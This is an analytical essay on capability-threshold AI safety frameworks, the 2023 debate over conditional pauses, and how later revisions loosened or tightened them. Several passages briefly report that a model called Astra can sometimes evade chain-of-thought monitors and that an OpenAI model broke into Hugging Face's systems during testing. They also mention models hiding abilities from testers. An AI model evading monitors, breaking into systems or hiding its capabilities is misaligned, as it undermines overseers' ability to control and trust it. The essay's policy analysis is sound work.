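# The incrementalist defense of capability-threshold AI safety frameworks

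## How capability-threshold frameworks work and how incrementalists defend them

A capability-threshold framework is a policy in which an AI developer names levels of dangerous ability that its models might reach and ties each level to safeguards. Typical safeguards are filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. About a dozen companies now have such a framework.

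The companies do not present these frameworks as complete. Incrementalists argue that an incomplete framework is still worth having because developers revise it and because it gradually builds habits, testing capacity and law. Critics argue that frameworks falsely reassure the public and reduce the pressure on developers to produce complete safety plans. They also say frameworks are partly safety-washing, in which developers use words or gestures to gain a reputation for more safety than they deliver.

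### From threat to safeguard

Capability-threshold frameworks are built from if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or delay. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early statement of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. One of its examples was biological weapons. METR reasoned that someone with enough training in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and that a language model that guided a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols would make the need for training less of a barrier.

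A developer first decides which threats to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy, tracks a capability only if OpenAI can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or irremediable, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research meet these criteria. Political persuasion does not, and OpenAI moved it out of the framework in 2025.

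OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology. A model reaches High if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without a human. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar thresholds. The lower one concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one concerns a well-funded team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic supposes there are some hundreds of these specialists.

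These definitions describe what a person could do with a model, which no single test measures directly, so developers use dangerous-capability evaluations as proxies. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and treats even that result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. If the automated tests are inconclusive, it can order slower studies with outside experts or real laboratory work.

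People then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has reached it, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The company's leadership may accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. The decision can be hard. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. In such cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

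Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, is the highest level it has defined in detail and put into use. ASL-3 includes classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls against theft of the weights. OpenAI requires comparable protections before it releases a model at the High level. In June 2025, as its models were nearing that level in biology, OpenAI described what it was doing to strengthen its protections. The 2025 framework lists no safeguards for the Critical level and requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified some.

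The meaning of "delay" depends on which safeguard is missing. Under METR's scheme, a developer that could not stop users from getting help with weapons would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. A developer that could not protect the weights would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was adequate. OpenAI's framework has a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

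The full sequence has occurred at least once at the top level, for cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later after judging the new safeguards sufficient. It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down.

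### Who adopted frameworks, and when

The first version of Anthropic's framework took effect on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more joined later and counts twelve companies with a published policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and the Korean firm Naver. Williams and Freund reached the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

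The early adopters have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions. The ninth, version 3.4, has been in force since July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. OpenAI replaced its first version in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. Companies also act outside the if-then rules. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause even when no threshold requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

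### What a framework leaves out

An end-to-end safety plan explains how a developer would keep risk acceptable all the way to superhuman AI. It would have to specify which safeguards suffice at each stage and what evidence would show that they work. It would also have to cover bad cases, such as a safeguard that stops working, a safeguard that the developer cannot build in time, or a model that hides its abilities from testers. A capability-threshold framework covers the next threshold or two in detail but gives little detail about what comes after.

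Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined because, it explained, nobody could yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on future tests or safeguards, and it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. The closest the policy comes to a full plan is a table of what the whole industry would have to do at each threshold, up to the automation of AI research. There Anthropic asks developers for "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It leaves open much of what that argument would contain, and it does not commit to meeting the standard alone.

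OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. If evidence shows that safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI commits to reviewing whether they are sufficient, but the framework doesn't say what happens if the review finds nothing better. Such a failure is plausible. One of OpenAI's main safeguards is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade those monitors when testers push it to.

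The Hugging Face break-in showed another gap in the framework. Many of its safeguards apply at deployment, and the model that broke in was still being tested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since broadened its approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections running from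 research through internal use to public release. Both go well beyond a list of thresholds, though a safety case for one training run does not cover the whole course of AI development.

In 2023, METR proposed a way to handle frameworks that do not yet specify safeguards for more advanced capabilities. Some abilities, such as automating AI research, would require protections far beyond anything then achievable, and METR suggested that a framework might commit its developer to pause indefinitely if such abilities appeared. An incomplete framework is tolerable under this design because development stops where the specified safeguards run out. This reasoning depends heavily on developers keeping their commitment to pause, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

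### The six premises

The incrementalist defense has six premises, spread over several documents, chiefly METR's founding statement and Anthropic's account of what it hoped its policy would achieve.

1. Revision: frameworks improve over time. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", and Williams and Freund think that current frameworks will not stay fit for purpose unless companies keep changing them.
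2. Habit: frameworks change how companies work. To write one, a developer has to turn general caution into specific commitments. Anthropic says that its policy acted as a forcing function, a public target that makes an organization finish work it would otherwise put off, and gives the ASL-3 classifiers as an example.
3. Measurement: frameworks build the capacity to test. A threshold is useless to a developer that cannot tell whether a model has reached it, so the developer has to design tests, run them regularly and find out where they go wrong.
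4. Template: frameworks become law. METR hoped that they would give the world "practice", leaving regulators with tried procedures and experienced people to hire. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from frontier developers.
5. Time: danger grows slowly enough for all this to work. METR expected the first policies within months, then outside criticism and practical experience, then field-tested policies "at some point", with regulation able to draw on them. Only the first step had a date.
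6. Non-displacement: frameworks do not weaken the demand for more. METR wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It edited that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that people would take frameworks for a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause.

Incrementalists conclude that adopting an incomplete framework now is better than having none. This does not imply that the remaining risk is acceptable, or that a developer with a framework is entitled to continue development. METR meant its proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, and both groups could accept this conclusion.

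Revision, Habit, Measurement and Template are separate benefits, and the incrementalist defense does not need all of them. Anthropic's classifiers would still be screening for weapons requests if no legislature had ever borrowed from a framework, and legislators would still have had a worked example if the classifiers had failed. A good test stays useful after a company withdraws the policy that prompted it. Revision is valuable mostly because a poor first framework can become a good one. A critic who shows that one of the benefits never occurred therefore weakens the defense but does not refute it, because the benefits that did occur might be enough if they are large.

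Each of these arguments depends on there being enough time. Rewriting a policy, training staff, validating a test and passing a law all take months or years, and if models become catastrophically dangerous first, the results come too late. Time may run out for some measures but not others. Safeguards that have been running since May 2025 offer some protection against novice weapon-makers whatever happens next, whereas a bill still in committee offers none.

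Non-displacement determines what "none" means in the conclusion. If the alternative to an incomplete framework is no policy at all, almost any benefit is enough to justify the framework. But suppose that without frameworks, public alarm would have produced something stronger, such as binding licences, an enforced pause or an end-to-end plan that developers had to publish before going further. Then the framework's benefits have to outweigh the lost chance of that stronger measure, and even all four together might fall short. How far short depends on how likely the stronger measure was and how much frameworks reduced that likelihood.

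## The 2023 debate over conditional pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. No developer did. After Anthropic published its RSP that September, people who feared that AI could kill everyone disagreed about whether a promise to pause under certain conditions was a realistic way to get a pause or would help companies avoid one. The debate took place that autumn, mostly on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Several defenders of these policies had helped create them.

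### The case for pausing on conditions

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, supplied the slogan in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should therefore campaign for developers and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He thought companies and legislators did not know what to do with a bare demand to pause but could adopt a policy. He suggested the same route to people who did want a permanent stop, with thresholds that no developer could meet.

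Hubinger's plan distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He believed that developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, with careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's abilities. Nobody knew how to run safety evaluations robustly, so developers would rely mainly on capability evaluations while models were weak. Every RSP would state openly that nobody yet knew what evidence could show that a model able to take over from humans was safe. Governments would turn the voluntary policies into hard rules. Once models came near the takeover level, developers would have to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. If they could not, the rules would bar them from building larger models and require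 them to move money and staff into research that might let them resume.

Hubinger's reasons for expecting conditional pauses to work were mostly political. He argued that companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict conditions that did not yet apply to them. Early wins would then give campaigners more influence. He also thought governments know how to respond when 80% of companies have accepted a standard and the other 20% are proceeding without it. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous had little to object to, because if they were right, the strict conditions would never take effect.

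Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center then housed METR, was more guarded. He thought a very good RSP, implemented well, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. One sceptic replied that few interventions have so large an effect. Another commenter offered the regulation of nuclear power or medicines as possible examples, though those rules are law and the policies under discussion were voluntary.

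Christiano accepted that a tenfold cut in risk would still leave a lot of it, and that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% risk of extinction. He thought a durable global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but that it would be hard to achieve, and he did not want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chips would pile up and allow faster progress afterwards, and development might move to laxer countries. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, since some developers would never adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. But he expected these policies to make regulation easier by giving governments information and tested procedures. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they would make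 regulation harder.

Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built very advanced systems soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once. Since they did not, he looked for something that people with very different views of the risk could support. Someone who finds talk of AI takeover far-fetched can still agree that a developer should stop if its model has a specific dangerous ability and the protections are not ready. Karnofsky hoped that such a wide consensus would lead to well-designed regulation. He added that agreeing on some conditions for a pause does not mean agreeing that they are the only ones.

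He also considered that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient. If political support for strict rules was strong, he argued, legislators would treat company policies as a minimum. If support was weak, having conditional pauses among the industry's standards would be a real gain. This argument depends on the assumption that RSPs do not affect political support. Several critics thought that RSPs, and the way people promoted them, would weaken that support.

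### Where the two rules differ

Hubinger's slogan implies that an RSP and a pause with a condition for ending it are much the same. Suppose that R is the condition that the next model is demonstrably safe enough, and T is a dangerous-capability evaluation. A pause advocate wants the developer to stop until R holds, while an RSP lets the developer continue until T fires and then requires it to stop until R holds. Depending on whether R holds and whether T has fired, four situations can arise before a developer builds its next model.

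| Situation | "Stop until R holds" | "Continue until T fires" |
|---|---|---|
| R holds, T has not fired | Continue | Continue |
| R holds, T has fired | Continue | Continue, if the policy lets R end the pause |
| R does not hold, T has fired | Stop | Stop |
| R does not hold, T has not fired | Stop | Continue |

The rules differ only in the last row, so they are equivalent if that row never occurs, meaning that a model's falling below the threshold is always good enough evidence of safety. This is plausible for weak models. If a developer can show that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, nobody needs to know what it would try to do. Hubinger's equivalence therefore depends, at least for the early years, on his claim that capability evaluations are reliable.

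Hazards that no test covers fall into the last row. To illustrate how much they matter with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that the next model has a catastrophic ability. The developer's tests cover 80% of the ways that could happen and detect 90% of the cases they cover. They therefore catch 72% of dangerous models, leaving a 1.4% chance that the developer goes ahead with a dangerous one. The policy cuts the risk by a factor of between three and four. To reach Christiano's factor of ten, the tests would have to catch 90% of dangerous models, for example by covering 95% of the ways and detecting 95% of the cases. These calculations assume that the developer always stops when a test detects a dangerous ability. If it stopped only half the time, the original policy would remove 36% of the risk.

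A pause has its own drawbacks in this example. If nobody can establish R for any model, the developer forgoes nineteen harmless models for every dangerous one, and safety researchers lose whatever they could have learned from them. People can also accept R by mistake, which would end the pause too early.

Hubinger argued that untested hazards would be rare. He expected most dangerous abilities to rise together, so that measuring any of them would give warning of the others, and he proposed checking for this correlation. One commenter objected that developers would break the correlation by working to suppress the particular abilities being tested. David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed the reliability claim in the comments on Hubinger's post. He wrote that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its developer has tested it, and that a model connected to tools and other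 software may do far more than the same model alone. He added that it would take years of research to find out how reliable the evaluations were.

Hubinger conceded that his original statement was "probably" too strong. He still thought the problem was manageable, because such techniques had not usually added much and a developer could test for the abilities that would make them work better. His most important answer was that a developer could keep its largest model mostly in-house, or give it only to a few partners whose software it could examine. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 counts against this answer, since OpenAI had not yet released the model responsible. Keeping a model in-house limits what outsiders can do with it, but protects much less against the model's own actions.

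The two rules also place the burden of proof differently. A developer that does not know whether its next model is dangerous has to stop under "stop until R holds" and may continue under "continue until T fires". In the LessWrong comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, Joe Collman argued that developers needed both tests for every problem anyone had thought of and strong evidence that there were no catastrophic problems nobody had thought of. If they could not estimate the risk of such unforeseen problems, he argued, they should pause until they could. Hubinger replied that this was why he wanted tests of understanding, which would require a developer to show that it would notice if something were wrong.

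Hubinger's plan thus changes rules partway. Once models might be able to take over, it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the pause advocates wanted. The two sides disagree about the years before that point, and about whether anyone will notice in time that it has arrived. Capability tests have to detect it, so the strict later rule still depends on the looser earlier one to trigger it.

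Enforcement is harder to compare, because either rule could be voluntary or a matter of law. The main difference is when the burden falls on the developer. A pause takes effect immediately, which explains why companies refuse it. An RSP restricts little until a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and by then the developer has a valuable new model and competitors close behind. Hubinger counted the delay as an advantage because it made companies more willing to sign. But a company that signed because of the delay has a reason to reconsider once the restrictions are about to apply. A regulator would also find a flat ban on large training runs easier to police, because discovering such a run would be enough to show a violation. Under an RSP, the regulator would have to judge whether the developer had tested the model properly.

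An RSP can also contain conditions that would never force a developer to pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its models reached ASL-3 before the matching safeguards were ready. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that the safeguards needed for further training were a checklist of security measures that Anthropic could carry out whenever it chose, so he could not see how they would ever force it to stop. Hubinger answered that a model might reach ASL-3 before the work was finished, and that Anthropic had promised to define conditions for the next level before it reached ASL-3. He agreed that the existing text was a relatively weak commitment to stop scaling. The two set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause for this reason.

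### The critics' alternatives

Siméon Campos, who was helping to write AI standards, compared RSPs with ordinary risk management. Under the international standard ISO 31000, an organization decides how much risk it will accept, looks for hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and reduces the risk until it is within the limit. METR and Anthropic had started from capabilities instead, and neither had said what probability of harm would be too high. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive by itself in the outside world. Campos objected that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, require reactor designs with a theoretical rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years.

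Campos had informally polled some forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and their answers were above 1% and as high as 5%. Anthropic has run models with ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but that is a poor test of the estimate, because even at 5% a year the chance of getting through the first eighteen months would be about 93%. Campos proposed that an independent body choose a representative panel to make such estimates and publish its methods. Until then, he wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to say plainly that they were not a basis for law.

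A defender of RSPs replied to Campos that existing RSPs were insufficient, but that the real disagreement was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. The defender expected governments to have many chances to revise the rules as AI became more important to the economy. Campos had doubted that there was enough time, and had asked for an example of a field where a similar framework had improved substantially within five years. His own example was aviation, where improvement had taken decades and a series of crashes.

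The reply is a fair defense of starting with something imperfect, but it does not supply the missing figures, and without them nobody can tell whether an RSP's safeguards are enough. Advocates of a pause have the same problem. Campos was in effect asking people to state an acceptable level of risk, and without one a pause has no definite end.

In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, Akash Wasil objected to how people presented RSPs. He described a motte-and-bailey, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thought a good RSP would name specific tests, the scores at which the developer would stop, and the safeguards it would then use, with reasons to think they would work. In his view, Anthropic's actual policy for its higher levels amounted to a promise to work something out later. He feared that policymakers would hear about the good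 version and assume it existed. He also objected to the suggestion that a moratorium was unrealistic. He argued that the chance of getting one depended partly on what respected organizations said about it, so they made it less likely by calling it unrealistic.

Another participant, Zach, answered that nobody had written the good version because how to do so was an unsolved research problem, and that Wasil could not have written much better commitments himself. Wasil agreed that the problem was unsolved. He thought he could probably produce better commitments with a week or two and a few advisers, though Anthropic might find them too burdensome to adopt. But he did not think it mattered much who could write better ones. Since no one could yet write an adequate policy, he argued, RSP supporters should tell governments clearly that the field was immature, that voluntary commitments were insufficient,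 and that the world might need to pause for decades. Hubinger said that he was glad people were asking for moratoriums and licensing, and that he had never claimed RSPs were all anyone needed. Pressed about his title, he said he meant that RSPs were the most effective way he knew of to implement a pause, which other commenters noted could be true even if RSPs did not work at all.

Public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave some support to Wasil's worry about presentation. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Adam Scholl quoted a podcast from that month in which Amodei recommended the policy because it "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". In the same interview, Amodei called an outright pause an extreme position that made little sense to him. A listener would have come away thinking of RSPs as the alternative to a pause, whereas Hubinger described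 them as a form of pause.

Some pause advocates rejected Hubinger's premise that they owed anyone a worked-out condition for resuming. A commenter named aaguirre explained that the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for a pause that actually happened and did not end until someone had positively demonstrated that the danger was gone. Nobody should presume the pause would be temporary, aaguirre argued, because developers might find that they did not know how to make the next generation of models safe, and doing so might not be possible. A company that paused "until" it judged things safe would also be under commercial pressure to reach that judgment quickly, so aaguirre wanted developers to prove safety to an outside body before they went on. Greg Colbourn wrote more bluntly that developers should stop building bigger systems, and that people could settle later whether and how to restart.

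Hubinger had already answered in his post that people who had no condition for resuming wanted a stop. He sympathized, but thought a stop asked companies and governments to give up too much present value. He thought the best way to get one would be an RSP with impossible thresholds. Colbourn said he could accept that if RSPs were going to be the standard approach anyway, though he thought AI had already passed the point at which such thresholds should apply.

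A different worry was that demanding precise conditions would do harm. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that people under pressure to specify those conditions would measure whatever was easy to measure and mistake the result for understanding. Hubinger replied that capability evaluations were already concrete and that he wanted the safety evaluations left explicitly blank until someone knew how to write them.

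By this point the two sides agreed on more than they admitted. Advocates of a pause would end it once there was proof of safety, but they could not say what would count as proof. Hubinger's plan did not define this either. The two sides disagreed about what developers should do while the question remained unanswered.

### Later verdicts

At the start of 2025, a LessWrong member reviewed Hubinger's post and found it mostly reasonable, but had a large reservation about voluntary RSPs. The reviewer wrote that these were not "pauses done right" because companies were unlikely to pause on their own until they had reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. The phrase could roughly describe RSPs imposed by regulation, ideally international regulation. The reviewer still thought voluntary policies were useful if companies were open about when they would proceed without adequate safety. But the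 reviewer thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023, seeing no obvious way to get 80% of companies to adopt a reasonable RSP in the time that might be left. Anthropic had also not yet written its requirements for ASL-4.

The argument resumed on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its main reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that it would fall behind less careful competitors. Some people saw this as a broken promise, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the experiment in self-restraint was over. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In the discussion that followed, he said that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had always relied on public policy to bring about pauses and had generally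 allowed for escape clauses. Hubinger similarly wrote that the case for RSPs had depended heavily on their turning into regulation, and that people should give that case less weight because regulation was now "extremely unlikely".

The posts from 2023 largely support the incrementalist defense. Karnofsky had written that RSPs alone were not enough, and Hubinger had made government action a step in his plan. However, the slogan does not mention government, and Hubinger had also defended Anthropic's own policy as a clear commitment to pause, so readers had some reason to think the voluntary version was supposed to work by itself. Hubinger's pessimism about regulation also needs qualifying, because several governments now require frameworks. But his plan needed laws that could stop a developer, and Karnofsky did not think any government had come close to requiring a pause under specified conditions.

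Habryka was much harsher in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought conditional commitments had been a huge waste of resources, and that people should have argued from the beginning for measures that slowed AI immediately, such as liability for harm or limits on data centres. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens," he wrote. One participant replied that Habryka's view of RSPs had aged better than their own and promised to explain why, but disagreed with significant parts of what he was now saying.

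Karnofsky thought the record counted more against advocates of an immediate pause. Political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of his hopes, but he had seen almost no support for an immediate halt and somewhat more for rules based on testing. He also preferred a pause at about the point where the original RSP would have required one, because he thought a global pause in 2023 would have prevented a great deal of safety research while barely reducing catastrophic risk. Habryka answered that he had never wanted people to work toward a sudden pause in 2023. Looking back, he would have chosen to halt at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027. Because the world was nowhere near able to coordinate such a halt, he wanted AI development to start slowing down as soon as possible.

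Karnofsky's judgment of 2023 is persuasive about that year's models, which turned out to be mostly harmless. It cannot show that developers were right to continue given what they knew then, and it does not apply to stronger models. Habryka's verdict was overstated even when he gave it, since about a dozen companies had published frameworks, and six months later OpenAI delayed a model that it thought might have reached a Critical threshold.

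## Living documents and whether revisions tightened them

A living document is one that its author has said in advance it will keep revising. Each version applies until the author replaces it. OpenAI (2025) called its framework a living document in February 2025 while promising to refine its thresholds, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had always intended its policy to be one. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

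Calling a framework a "living document" does not indicate how it will change. A revision can tighten a requirement, loosen it, clarify it or change which dangers the framework covers, and many revisions do several of these at once. Anthropic comes closest to promising a direction in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals introduced in 2026. It commits to trying not to make those goals less ambitious simply because it cannot reach them. Anthropic's policy has no such rule for revisions to its own text.

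### Scoring a revision

The number of versions is not evidence for the Revision premise, since a company could rewrite its framework every month and weaken it each time. One can score a change by comparing what the old and new texts require for a model of the same ability. The new text may require more or less protection, require it earlier or later, or require more or less checking by outsiders. A revision that changes none of these is a clarification. If a revision adds a danger to the framework or removes one, the score applies only to that danger.

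Holding capability fixed matters because developers add safeguards as their models improve, even if the framework stays the same. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for example, it was applying an existing rule.

The Revision premise also holds only if requirements tighten at least as fast as the danger grows. Suppose that safeguards let through one in ten misuse attempts, and that the next model makes each successful attempt three times as harmful. The safeguards must then let through only about one in thirty to keep expected harm constant. Defenders concede that the first frameworks were inadequate, so revisions that only kept pace with the danger would still be inadequate.

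OpenAI's framework is missing safeguards for its Critical level, so a developer that reaches that level has to stop. Adding the safeguards will make the framework longer and look stricter, but it will also allow the developer to continue.

The table applies the rule to the changes since each company's first version.

| Version | Protection at the same capability | When it is due | Outside checking |
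|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Mixed | Later, with less frequent tests | More |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | More, through new thresholds | Later, with no deadline for defining the next tests | Same |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Less, with more insiders excluded | Same | Same |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Less that Anthropic must do alone | Later, with delay depending on competitors | More |
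| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Same | Same, or later on one reading | Same |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Same | Same | More |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Same | Probably later for new biological weapons | Same |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Later for AI research | Mixed |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Mixed, with fewer dangers tracked | No clear change | No clear change |
| OpenAI's new rules, August 2026 | More, but not yet in the framework | Earlier, during training | Same |
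| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | More, but dependent on competitors | No clear change | Same |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | More, with manipulation added | Earlier, before some internal use | Same |

The first three versions of Google DeepMind's framework are the best support for the premise that revisions tighten these documents. Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and its record is mostly evidence against net tightening. The company now discloses more and gives outsiders a larger role, but it has weakened or removed several fixed rules that could have made it stop.

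### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0. Three tightened the policy: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and more internal and external review. Five loosened it. Anthropic made its full tests less frequent and dropped a fixed safety margin from its testing method. It stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, removed two kinds of attack from its basic security standard, and allowed lighter checks for internal and trusted users.

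One of the remaining changes redefined a term, and two are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. Under one of these, Anthropic, which had chosen its tests in advance, now had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This puts the burden of proof on the company but also lets it choose the evidence. Counting the changes is also a crude measure, because the new threshold for AI research may matter more than several of the others combined.

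In version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise Hubinger had cited, which was to define its ASL-4 tests before it developed ASL-3 models. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 less than two months later.

The explanation is reasonable, since a model may advance in biology without advancing equally in AI research. Version 2.1 also named thresholds in both fields that would require more than ASL-3. But Anthropic would have visibly broken the original promise if it had gone ahead without the definitions, whereas it can keep the new one by reviewing the list without changing it.

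In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped defining future levels as lists of controls, an approach it had come to think "overly rigid". It now uses ASLs only for safeguards already in place. Under version 2.1, a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Version 3.1 has a similar threshold for expert-backed teams, but for that threshold Anthropic commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It includes stronger security, roughly enough to resist most operations by leading state hackers, only in its recommendations to the whole industry.

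In exchange, outsiders got more to examine. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also describes recent changes to the policy. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold, and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company assess the full text and comment publicly. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund valued the Risk Reports and Roadmap, but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

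Mandatory outside review therefore depends on the AI research threshold, which Anthropic has reworded twice since version 3.0. Version 3.1 required AI progress to be twice as fast as expected without AI's help, in a way that could lead to further acceleration. Suppose researchers would make one unit of progress this year without AI tools and two with them, but also made two last year. That doubling could have met the version 3.1 threshold, but it does not meet the one in version 3.4 because overall progress is no faster than before.

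Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is some evidence that it hasn't begun. This may describe the danger better, but it still postpones the requirement in a case where AI has doubled the speed of research.

The May 2026 change to the upper biology threshold probably has a similar effect. In version 3.1, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" an expert-backed team. It now asks whether a team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. The new threshold is more precise but seems harder for a model to meet.

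### When a competitor is already dangerous

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Version 2.0 extended this marginal-risk clause to a much more ordinary situation. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic left this change out of its list of notable changes in version 2.0.

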